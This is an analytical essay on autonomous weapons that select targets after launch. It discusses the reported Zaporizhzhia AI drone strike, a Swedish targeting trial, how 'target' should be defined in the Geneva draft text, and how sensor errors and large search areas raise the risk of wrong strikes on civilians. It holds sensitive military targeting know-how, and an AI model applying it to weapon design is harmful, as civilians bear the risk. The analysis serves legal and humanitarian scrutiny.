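| Harpy on a search | Radars in the library | Search area drawn by a planner | Hours, up to the limit of the fuel | Left to the weapon |
| HARM fired at a known radar | A radar the crew has detected | Where that radar stands | About four and a half minutes | Chosen by the crew |
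| Sensor-fuzed submunitions | Armoured vehicles | Patch around a known group | Seconds | Group chosen by the crew; vehicle left to each submunition |
| SPICE-250 in standard use | Type selected by the pilot | Around the assigned target | Length of the flight | Chosen by the pilot |
| Sari's hypothetical weapon | Several, with criteria for ranking | Search area | Length of the flight | Left to the weapon |
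| Kargu-2 in Libya | Not established | Near the retreating forces | Not established | Not established |

Scharre and Horowitz suggest calling weapons "human-targeted" when a person picks the specific target and "self-targeted" when the weapon does. "Self-targeted" is clearer than "autonomous", but it can obscure how much the crew has decided. A Harpy crew has chosen a category of target, a search area and a period, and each choice rules out many objects. The weapon should not attack a radar that is missing from its library, lies outside the search area or switches on after the fuel has run out.

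If a pilot assigns a SPICE-250 to one launcher and it hits another, the strike is a mistake, as it would be for a missile meant for one particular destroyer. A Harpy does what the crew asked when it hits any listed radar in a district, even if the crew regrets the strike after learning where the radar stood.

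## Weapons sent to a chosen place to pick an object there

A weapon sent to a vehicle park or a fuel depot may attack an object there that nobody has chosen. The person who sends it may name one site or draw a zone on a map.

How much a person decides by choosing the place depends on what it contains. If a depot holds only identical army fuel lorries, it matters little which one the weapon picks. But if a civilian tanker has driven in to make a delivery, the choice matters a great deal, and the person has left it to the weapon.

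### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account is Kramer's New York Times report of 24 August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Kramer interviewed drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

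They told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, it chose the object to attack, most likely propane tanks, which its software was trained to recognize. This went further than the image recognition both armies already used, which guides a drone through its final approach after a pilot has picked the target.

The drone failed to get round a building near the station and never reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On this account, the three people died because the drone navigated badly, and a better choice of object at the station would not have saved them.

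Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. A week before the strike, its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said the armed forces were introducing AI, including for drones, according to Interfax's *Белоусов заявил о внедрении ИИ в применение дронов* (2026). He was announcing a general policy, which doesn't help establish what happened in Zaporizhzhia.

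### What investigators found and what they inferred

Kramer's report and Meduza's summary of it in *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) give five main reasons for calling the drone autonomous.

| Finding | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for contact with an operator | Wreckage | Nobody steered the drone by radio |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones, including the one that killed | Ukrainian account of the flight | Nobody steered the drone by radio |
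| A minicomputer made by Nvidia | Wreckage; reporters photographed two, and Nvidia confirmed the model | The drone could process camera images on board |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian officials who read the computer's memory | The drone could follow a route by landmarks |
| Code showing the kinds of object to attack | Ukrainian officials who read the computer's memory | The drone could pick an object at the end of the route |

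The first four findings would also fit a simpler weapon that follows landmarks to a fixed point and explodes there. Such a weapon needs no operator or antenna, but it could use a camera, a computer and pictures of the ground. Only the code indicates that the drone could choose an object, and Kramer relies on what Ukrainian officials told him about the code.

The code seems better proof than the Nvidia computer that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, though Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the computer "is the best proof". The computer is a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars, and investigators have found it in several types of Russian weapon. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence announced on 12 August that it had found one in a new cruise missile. The computer makes image recognition possible, but investigators cannot tell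 from its presence alone whether a weapon used it to choose a target or only to navigate.

Ukrainian officials showed reporters debris from two drones that had failed to explode, not from the one that killed three people. Meduza points out that the wreck of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The officials said that the readable computer came from the Zaporizhzhia attack, which could have meant the fatal drone or another in its group. It is reasonable to infer, though unconfirmed, that the fatal drone worked like the intact ones, since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July.

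It is even less certain that the fatal drone chose a target at all. It may have detected a tank and started towards it before hitting the wall, or it may still have been following landmarks. Investigators would need a record of what the software detected in the last seconds to find out, and the published findings include none. The statement that the drone chose propane tanks therefore describes what the software could do and probably would have done.

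### What the operators knew

If the station was the intended destination, the people who launched the drone knew where it was going and roughly when it would arrive. They could expect fixed pumps and tanks there, and a map or satellite photograph would have shown the surrounding buildings. They could not know who would be there when the drone arrived, but they had every reason to expect people at a petrol station in a city. Without a radio link, they could not call the drone off if someone walked into view.

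The choice of site may have been part of a pattern. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Meduza. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the tests targeted pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and military recruitment centres, though he adds that the reason for choosing these targets is unclear. A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object, and neither Kramer nor Meduza reports any military use of this one.

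On these facts, people chose the civilian site before the drone took off. At most, the software chose which part of the station to hit. Any tank or pump there would have put much the same people in danger, so this choice was close to choosing an aim point, the spot on a target where a weapon strikes. Similarly, nobody would say that an anti-ship missile chose its own target because it steered for the middle of the hull.

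All of this depends on the destination, and Kramer does not explain how the investigators established it. They may have read it from the stored route or inferred it from where the drones came down. If the operators had instead told the drones to look for propane tanks anywhere in the city, the software would have picked the station, and the operators would have known far less about where the drones would strike.

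### Testing the claim that the drone chose its own target

The headline *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, is accurate if "target" means a tank and wrong if it means the station. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), is more explicit, stating that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". If Kramer's sources are right, people selected the station and the drone struck a wall.

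To spare the petrol station, someone would have had to enter a different destination or cancel the launch. Software that recognized propane tanks perfectly would have made the attack more destructive. Someone who mistakenly believes that the software picked the station will blame a fault in its training or image recognition.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects. Kushnikov's description fits the reported facts better. Minaiev is right that no person approved the final choice of object, but his warning would be stronger if Russia sent the same drone to a place where that choice mattered more.

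Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. That description is accurate for the final approach, but it omits the person who entered the destination. Bondar makes the narrower claim that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

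### A trial on a Swedish range

In January 2026, a Swedish drone flew over a test range in Karlskoga during a demonstration by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. Its software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and flew the drone to it. The drone then dropped an explosive charge. Amir (2026) reported the trial in September for the technology site TechRadar, in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. According to the full headline, the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

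People had defined the mission and its limits, and a person pressed the button to start it. InternetUA's *Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль і вразив її* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Amir's report, reports that a pilot stood by with a continuous datalink but never intervened. The drone did not need the link to detect, rank or select objects. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the software. Its page *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes onboard logic that selects targets "based on mission requirements" and on data about the surroundings.

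"NATO-backed" in the headline probably refers to the company, Scaleout, which NATO's innovation accelerator for young technology firms selected in February 2025 (Uppsala University, *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, 2025). The selection does not mean that NATO has approved the drone for use.

The software in this trial chose which object to attack as well as where to aim. The vehicle was one of several separate objects, and a different ranking would have sent the drone to another. The people who set the mission had decided what kinds of object counted and probably what made one more valuable than another, but the software applied those preferences. A person who knew only the borders on the map could not have said which vehicle the drone would hit on the Swedish range, whereas anyone who knew the destination in Zaporizhzhia knew most of what mattered about that attack.

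The trial is weak evidence about how such a drone would perform in combat. The organizers controlled the range and presumably knew every vehicle on it, so a poor choice of target would have had few consequences for them. A zone near a front line may contain ambulances, abandoned vehicles and people that nobody planned for. The published accounts describe one successful attack but not how many were attempted. BAE's press release on the three-day event did not mention the hit, according to InternetUA.

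### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot, according to the country's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), published on 31 July, reports an interview he gave the Times after his dismissal. Fedorov said Ukrainian forces had used the drone in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but that it had not gone into mass production. He had been in a position to know, though he also named this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to a private company.

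His description of the drone as one that "chooses targets" is too vague to compare it with the other two. An operator might send it to a particular airfield to attack an aircraft there, which would resemble the Zaporizhzhia launch, or along a coast to attack any radar or launcher it came across, which would be a search much like the Harpy's. When Meduza wrote about the tests in August, nobody had reported any deaths from them, and no fuller account seems to have appeared since.

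More is known about an older Ukrainian test, which a drone manufacturer confirmed in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The journal's later article *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024 and still treats the report as unconfirmed.

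If the report is right, the drones in that test were instructed to attack everything, so the only safeguard was sending them to a place where everything was believed to be hostile. A medic or a villager who had stayed behind would have been as much a target as a soldier. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a much narrower target profile and was sent to a much smaller area, but it endangered civilians more predictably because its operators had chosen a place where civilians buy fuel.

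### Site or object under sub-paragraph 1A

Sub-paragraph 1A of the Geneva text excludes a system from counting as autonomous when people determine the specific target or group of targets, so the status of these weapons depends on what "target" means. If the target in Zaporizhzhia was the station, people determined it, and the drone would count as a guided weapon with an unusually complex way of choosing its aim point. If the target was a propane tank, people supplied only a description and a place to look, and the drone would count as autonomous.

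Neither meaning of "target" works in every case. If any place can be a target, an operator can exclude the Harpy, which the text is plainly meant to cover, by naming a whole district as the target. If everything a weapon can distinguish is a target, a missile that picks one section of a bridge counts as autonomous even though a person chose the bridge. The exclusion needs a limit between the two, and the text does not give one.

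The chair's distinction between an identified group and a class of targets helps a little. Suppose the Russian operators had studied a photograph of the station, seen three tanks and sent the drone to hit any of them. They would have identified a group, and the exclusion would probably apply. If they had assumed that a petrol station has tanks, they would have had only a class in mind. The drone, its code and its route could be identical in both cases, so investigators could not tell from the wreckage which had happened. They would need to know what the operators had looked at before launch.

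The Swedish drone is easier to classify. It chose among separate objects within a search area, and the people who drew the map left that choice open. It therefore most likely falls within the characterization. The pilot who was ready to step in probably doesn't change this, because the chair also said that the text covers systems based on what they can do. Fedorov's drone would fall within it too if it searches an area for a kind of object. If its operators send it to a single installation, it raises the same question as the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

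An operator can remove much of this ambiguity by recording, before launch, both the place and the objects there that the weapon may hit. For example, "any of the three tanks behind the petrol station" specifies both, while "the petrol station" specifies only the place. Anyone reviewing the more specific order can see that a person chose to attack a civilian site.

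## How sensor errors limit what a match can prove

An order to hit any of the three tanks behind a petrol station works only if the weapon can use its sensors to tell a propane tank from a water tank. A match is the weapon's finding that a sensed object fits its target profile. People who launch a weapon at a designated target have usually identified the object by other means beforehand, but with a search-after-launch weapon, the match may be the only evidence of what the object is. Sari points out that knowing rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not settle whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

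### From signal to match

A sensor measures something physical, such as heat, light, sound or radio waves. Software then finds the parts of the signal that might be objects (detection) and works out what kind of object each one is (classification). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that recognizes objects in radar images, divides the task into these two steps. To classify an object, the software scores how well the measurements fit the target profile. If the score reaches a set threshold, the weapon treats the object as a match.

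Suppose a tank in the open scores 0.95 against the target profile, a civilian lorry 0.62 and a tank under a net 0.58. With a threshold of 0.6, the weapon matches the first tank and the lorry but misses the netted tank. The lorry is a false match, meaning a match with an object that is not the intended kind of target. A threshold of 0.7 would exclude the lorry, but the weapon would also miss any real target that scored 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 would match both tanks but also the lorry. No threshold sorts all three objects correctly, because the lorry scores higher than the netted tank.

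Whether a missed object or a false detection matters more depends on the task. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether adjusting the detection threshold to the weather can recover objects that a car's camera would otherwise miss, and how many false detections this adds. A driver would accept some needless braking to avoid hitting a pedestrian. For a weapon, a missed target usually means a wasted munition or a surviving enemy radar, while a false match can kill civilians.

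The threshold cannot correct a badly chosen target profile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) begins its list of factors that determine a weapon's performance with whether the profile fits the legal definition of a military objective. If a profile describes a type of lorry that both an army and local hauliers drive, the weapon will attack hauliers even when its sensor and software work perfectly.

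### How often a match is right

Even a low rate of false matches can make most matches wrong if real targets are rare. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows why:

share of matches that are right = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here h is the share of real targets that the weapon matches, f is the share of other objects that it matches by mistake, and b is the base rate, the share of objects it examines that are real targets.

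Suppose a weapon matches 90% of real targets and 1% of other objects. If it examines 10,000 objects and 5,000 are real targets, it makes 4,500 correct matches and 50 false ones, so a match is right 98.9% of the time. If only 100 of the 10,000 objects are real targets, the same weapon makes 90 correct matches and 99 false ones, so a match is right 47.6% of the time.

Now suppose bad conditions cause the weapon to mistake 5% of the other objects for targets, up from 1%, while it still finds 90% of real targets.

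| False matches among other objects | Matches that are right if half the objects are real targets | Matches that are right if 1% are real targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 15.4% |

The bad conditions make little difference where real targets are common, but where targets are rare, more than four in five matches are now wrong. A stricter threshold that cut the false-match rate to 0.1% and the correct-match rate to 70% would make a match right 87.6% of the time at the 1% base rate, but the weapon would miss 30 of the 100 real targets instead of 10.

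Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, describes another imaginary weapon in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). It recognizes 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The share of its matches that are correct depends heavily on how many buses it examines for each armoured vehicle, which Trumbull does not specify. If it examines equal numbers of each, about 91% of its matches are armoured vehicles. With ten buses for each armoured vehicle, about half its matches are buses.

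He suggests keeping the weapon at least 500 feet from schools and launching it at night. The distance makes a match more trustworthy because the weapon examines fewer buses. Launching at night mainly protects children, since a bus is probably empty then. But an empty school bus is still a civilian object, and if the weapon relies on an ordinary camera, darkness may make it confuse a bus with its target more often.

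Choosing a target before launch has much the same effect as raising the base rate. A soldier who locks a missile on to one tank has already excluded the farm lorries nearby, so it does little harm if the missile's sensor is fairly poor at telling tanks from lorries. A search-after-launch weapon has to exclude the lorries itself, and the more objects it examines, the more chances it has to make a mistake. Its crew also may not know the base rate, and they cannot work out how far to trust a match on a road if nobody has counted the civilian traffic there.

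### Direct evidence and stand-ins

The Harpy's sensor detects radar transmissions, which are closely tied to what makes an air-defence radar worth attacking, because the radar has to transmit to find aircraft. However, a transmission does not prove that its source is an enemy radar. Near Najaf, it did not show whose radar the pilot was firing at, and an enemy can set up a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar.

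A system that identifies tanks by camera uses their appearance as a proxy for military status. A turret and tracks don't make a vehicle a military objective, but vehicles that have them nearly always belong to an army. Appearance is a poor proxy for lorries and pickups, since soldiers and farmers may drive the same model. A lorry may be a military objective because of the ammunition in the back, which an overhead camera cannot see. The ICRC argues that military use depends on contextual cues that are "ill-suited to generalized target profiles". That seems right for lorries and buildings, but the problem seems much smaller for warships.

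Heat is also only indirect evidence of what a target is. Infrared cameras can show vehicles in the dark and through some camouflage, but buses have warm engines too. A tank's heat pattern depends on how recently its engine ran and on the weather earlier in the day, so the same tank can match a target profile at noon but not at dawn.

Neither a radar transmission nor a vehicle's shape shows that the crew is trying to surrender, that a family is sheltering next door or that the army has given the vehicle to a relief agency. The ICRC says autonomous weapons struggle to recognize wounded or surrendering soldiers. Engineers could train software to look for raised hands or a red cross, but this would be a separate recognition task with its own errors. The dangerous error would be failing to detect such a sign, because the weapon would then strike someone the law protects.

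### Recognition under unfamiliar conditions

Recognition software usually performs best on images like those it was trained on. Two studies from TNO, a Dutch research organization that works for the armed forces, measured how much performance falls when the images change. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained software on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs without camouflage and 303 in which branches, nets or special coverings hid parts of the vehicle.

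*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could find vehicles in infrared drone images, without having to tell one type from another. The training images came from three collections, most of them shot from 80 to 120 metres up. The test images came from a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint and a fifth shot from only 5 to 20 metres. A third study, *WiSE-OD* (2025), added simulated noise, blur, fog and snow to infrared images.

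All three report average precision, a single score out of 100 for how well software finds, labels and locates objects across all thresholds. *WiSE-OD* uses a more lenient version, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | What changed | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Camouflage | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Eker and colleagues | New images, similar viewpoint | 63.3 | 50.8 |
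| Eker and colleagues | New images, much lower flight | 63.3 | 25.6 |
| *WiSE-OD*, one version of the software | Simulated random noise | 73.4 | 26.5 |

The camouflage test did not measure how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank, so its result is limited evidence about the risk to civilians. The photographs were mostly close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to find, and six of the seven types had similar hulls, tracks and turrets. Most of the difficulty was therefore in telling one armoured vehicle from another. Confusing a Leopard with a T-90 may lead to an attack on one's own side.

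When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the low-flying collection to the training set, the score on that collection rose from 25.6 to 52.3, still below the 63.3 on familiar images. So about 27 points of the drop came from unfamiliarity, and the rest probably reflects a harder set of images. A change of height and viewpoint was enough to lower the score, even though nobody in the images was trying to hide.

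These scores cannot be used in Bayes' rule, because a score of 56.8 does not mean that 56.8% of matches are right, and it does not give the rate of false matches at the threshold a weapon would use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* identifies the same gap in research on bad weather, and notes how few real images some test sets contain. One collection of foggy street scenes has 101. The published studies show that performance falls, often steeply, but they don't provide the numbers a commander would need to judge a particular match.

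Reports from the field are less detailed but support the same conclusion. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a 2026 article on the Air Force Times website that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. The article also repeats Pentagon figures published in 2024 for Maven, an American system that helps analysts find targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so the figures are better evidence that conditions affect accuracy than of how accurate such systems are now.

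An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (RFE/RL, June 2026) that Russian forces were painting military vehicles in vivid patterns that could hide them from Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a painted vehicle no longer resembles the images used to train the drones' software. Engineers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, but the Russians can then change the patterns.

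Camouflage mostly causes missed targets. This endangers civilians only indirectly, for example if a frustrated operator lowers the threshold to catch more vehicles and gets more false matches too. Decoys produce false matches directly, and neither TNO study included any. Suppose the invented weapon scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets and 100 are decoys that match just as often. It makes 90 correct matches, 90 with decoys and 98 with other objects, so fewer than one match in three is correct.

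### Why 90% confidence is not a 90% chance

Recognition software often attaches a confidence score, such as 90%, to its result. Engineers fit the calculation behind this score to training data, and its output may not match the probability that the object is a target. To check whether it does, they have to collect many results with scores of about 90% and count how many are right. If nine in ten are, the score is well calibrated for that kind of image and that mix of objects.

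Changed conditions can make confidence scores unreliable. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which experimental software trained to recognize a missile seen at a slant received images of several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software was right about 25% of the time but gave its accuracy as 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. The test is old and his figures were rough, but newer software can fail in the same way. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) examines how many objects software trained on clear days finds in fog, rain, snow or darkness, and how reliable its confidence scores are in those conditions.

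A different base rate can make a calibrated score wrong even if every object looks exactly as it did in testing. Suppose engineers calibrate the score on a set in which half the objects are real targets. In that set, a score of 90% means odds of nine to one that the object is a target. If only 1% of the objects in the search area are targets, the odds that any one of them is a target are 1 to 99 before the sensor reading. Because the odds in the test set were even, Bayes' rule multiplies the new odds by nine. The result is 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%, although the display would still read 90%.

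Software can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose that most of the tanks in its training photographs stood on churned mud, and the software learned to rely on the mud. It would correctly match a real tank in a muddy field with high confidence, but it might match a tractor there too. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's test for such cases. On his account, someone knows that an object is a tank only if they would not believe it was a tank if it were something else, and would still believe it was a tank if the circumstances were slightly different. The software in the muddy field fails the first condition, and engineers cannot tell this from its confidence score. They can look for such shortcuts by testing the software with tractors on mud and tanks on tarmac, but only if they have thought of mud as a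 possible cue.

### What better sensors would solve

Some of these errors are largely faults of today's equipment that better sensors will remove. *DinoRADE* (2026) compares ways of detecting pedestrians and vehicles around a car. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, performed much worse in bad weather, while radar stayed fairly steady. Combining radar with a camera improved results in ordinary weather and kept them robust in bad weather. Even so, in one published scene the combined system correctly detected a pedestrian 37 metres away but also reported a false object right beside them.

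Better training data also helps. Stein and colleagues used image-generating software to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs, which raised the recognition software's score on real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9 without making it worse on uncamouflaged vehicles. The gain made up for less than half of the drop that camouflage had caused. They also tuned the image-generating software separately on real examples of each type of camouflage. When half the training images came from the tuned software, the score for vehicles under the special coverings rose to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles was 64.9, because training that helps with one kind of camouflage can make software worse at recognizing vehicles under another.

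Adding sensors helps most when they make different mistakes. A plywood tank may fool a camera but not an infrared sensor, unless someone has put a heater inside it. But if a lorry is the same model the army uses, the camera, infrared sensor and radar will all correctly identify the model, and their agreement gives no further evidence about who is driving it.

Reducing false matches would also lessen the base-rate problem, but not remove it. Suppose engineers cut the invented weapon's false matches from 1% to 0.1% and it still found 90% of real targets. Where 1% of objects are targets, a match would then be right about 90% of the time, up from 47.6%. About one strike in ten would still hit the wrong thing.

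The arithmetic leaves out objects of the right kind that nobody may attack. If a crew has clearly surrendered but is still inside its tank, the tank fits the profile as well as it did before the surrender. A test would record the match as correct, and a sharper image of the hull would only raise the match score.

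## How a larger search area raises the risk of a wrong strike

The more objects a weapon examines, the more likely it is to hit the wrong one, and the person who launches it limits that number by setting the search area. The risk ultimately depends on how much of that area the weapon actually examines before it strikes. A munition that may search 100 square kilometres could find a match in the first two and not search the rest. If it finds no match, it may cover all 100, and if it circles, it may examine the same road several times. The crew knows the size of the search area at launch, but not how much of it the weapon will examine.

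### One launcher among civilian vehicles

Suppose a weapon is searching for a single missile launcher, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area. The area also contains, on average, two civilian vehicles per square kilometre that resemble the launcher. The weapon recognizes the launcher 90% of the time and mistakes each civilian vehicle for it 1% of the time. It examines each object once, in random order, and strikes the first match. These figures are invented.

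The calculation starts with m, the number of false matches to expect if the weapon examined the whole area without striking anything:

m = density × area × false-match rate

For 25 square kilometres, m is 2 × 25 × 0.01, or 0.5, so a complete search would produce one false match for every two launches.

To hit the launcher, the weapon has to reach it without making a false match on the way. If the launcher is the first object it meets, nothing can go wrong before then. If the launcher is the last, the chance of getting that far is e^−m (e is a constant, about 2.718), which comes to 61%. Averaged over every possible position, the chance is (1 − e^−m)/m, or 79%. The weapon must then recognize the launcher, which it does 90% of the time:

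chance of striking the launcher = 0.9 × (1 − e^−m)/m = 71%

The weapon strikes nothing if it fails to recognize the launcher and makes no false match anywhere in the area. The chance of that is 0.1 × e^−m, or 6%. In the remaining 23% of launches, it strikes a civilian vehicle.

| Search area | Civilian vehicles, on average | m | Strikes the launcher | Strikes nothing | Strikes a civilian vehicle | Average area examined |
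|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 2 | 0.02 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.5 km² |
| 25 km² | 50 | 0.5 | 71% | 6% | 23% | 12 km² |
| 100 km² | 200 | 2 | 39% | 1% | 60% | 30 km² |

A search area 100 times as large makes a wrong strike about 55 times as likely. The risk grows less than the area because the weapon usually hits something before it has searched most of the ground. With 100 square kilometres to search, it examines about 30 on average. At 0.02 false matches per square kilometre, that gives a 60% risk of a wrong strike.

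The weapon also strikes something in 99% of launches over the largest search area, compared with 90% over the smallest. A commander who counted strikes without checking what was hit would therefore conclude that the weapon works best over the largest area.

### What a published model found

In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) derived the same formula for single-use weapons that search without an operator. He taught at the US Air Force Institute of Technology and had managed a demonstration programme for such a weapon. He multiplied the density of lookalikes by the false-match rate to get a "false target attack rate", the expected number of false attacks per square kilometre, which is 0.02 in the invented example.

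In one of his cases, a weapon searches 50 square kilometres with an 80% chance of recognizing its target and an 80% chance of destroying what it hits. His formula gives a 62% chance of success at 0.001 false attacks per square kilometre, 50% at 0.01 and 13% at 0.1. He reports that earlier analyses found the false attack rate to be the "single most critical factor" in whether such weapons succeed. His measure of success treats hitting a rock and hitting a bus the same, as a wasted munition.

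Jacques also shows why a good test result gives only limited confidence. Engineers can fly a sensor over known objects, without releasing a weapon, and measure how often it mistakes a particular kind of object for a target. But the density of such objects depends on where the weapon will search. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks in a desert search for a Scud launcher than in a search for a command van around a highway junction. He therefore recommends repeating the analysis with different densities and false-match rates.

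His simulations agreed with his formulas to within 6%. This is a good check on the mathematics, but the simulations and formulas are based on largely the same assumptions, so their agreement is only weak evidence of how a real weapon would perform.

Jacques also found that false attacks reduce success much less when there are many real targets. If the hypothetical area held one launcher in every ten square kilometres, the chance of a wrong strike would level off at about 18% as the area grew, because the weapon would usually reach a launcher first.

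### Where the simple model goes wrong

In the model, the launcher is always somewhere in the search area. If a real launcher has driven away, the weapon can strike only a civilian vehicle or nothing, and the chance of a wrong strike becomes 2%, 39% or 86% for the three areas in the table.

Planners may respond to this uncertainty by drawing a larger search area. Suppose there is an even chance that the launcher is inside a particular area of 25 square kilometres, and it is certain to be inside a larger area of 100 square kilometres that includes the first. Searching the larger area raises the chance of hitting the launcher only from 35% to 39%, but raises the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from 31% to 60%. The larger area is more likely to contain the launcher, but it also contains 150 more vehicles that the weapon could strike first.

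Civilian vehicles also cluster in car parks, at markets and along main roads. Suppose half of all 25-square-kilometre areas contain no civilian vehicles and the other half contain four per square kilometre. The average density is still two per square kilometre, and the average risk of a wrong strike falls slightly, from 23% to about 20%. But the risk is zero in the empty areas and 39% in the busy ones, so no launch carries the average risk. A strike in a crowded car park is also likely to hurt more people than one on an empty road.

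Two weapons with the same false-match rate of 1% can pose different risks. One makes random errors, mistaking any civilian vehicle for a launcher on one look in 100. The other mistakes only one model of van, which makes up 1% of the traffic, but does so every time. On a single pass over ordinary countryside, they are about equally dangerous. If they make ten passes over one square kilometre that contains no launcher, the first weapon's chance of a wrong strike rises from 2% to about 17%, while the second's stays the same. But sending the second weapon near a depot full of those vans would almost guarantee a wrong strike.

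Weapons that use the same recognition software can also mistake the same object for a target. Jacques gives an example in which some kinds of object are more deceptive than others, and a weapon mistakes a lookalike for a target 10% of the time on average. Once one weapon has made that mistake, the chance that a second will make it with the same object is 14.5%, because the object is then more likely to be one of the more deceptive kinds. If both weapons see the object from the same side in the same light, the second may repeat the error nearly every time.

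Requiring a second weapon to agree before a strike prevents fewer mistakes if the two weapons tend to make the same errors. In Jacques's example, both weapons would mistake the average lookalike for a target 1.45% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. He calculated that requiring agreement could raise the chance of success from 20% to 49% where false attacks were common, but he assumed independent errors in that calculation.

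### Open sea, an emptied front line and a town

Because m depends on density multiplied by area, doubling the number of lookalikes per square kilometre adds as much risk as doubling the search area. The next table compares the invented weapon in three places, using invented densities and a constant false-match rate of 1%. A real sensor would probably make different errors at sea than in a street.

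| Place | Lookalikes per km² | Wrong strike, 1 km² searched | Wrong strike, 25 km² searched | Wrong strike, 100 km² searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.01 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Emptied front line | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Town | 200 | 60% | 98% | Over 99% |

Searching one square kilometre of this town carries the same risk of a wrong strike as searching 100 square kilometres of the countryside in the earlier example, because each area contains 200 lookalikes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that whether a weapon's use is permissible usually depends far more on the context and limits of that use than on the system itself.

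The labels in the table can mislead, however. A fishing ground or a strait counts as "sea" but may be crowded with ships. A front line is empty only if the people who lived there have left and no ambulance or aid lorry has driven in since. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) note in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* that the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, while the Geneva draft would confine them to a "defined perimeter". A perimeter limits the search area but not the number of objects inside it that resemble the target.

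The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small American munition designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres). Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, says the Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it, because leaders thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A datalink could have reduced that risk but would have added cost and new weaknesses. Work is a former deputy secretary of defense, so he is well placed to know, but he gives no error rates from the tests.

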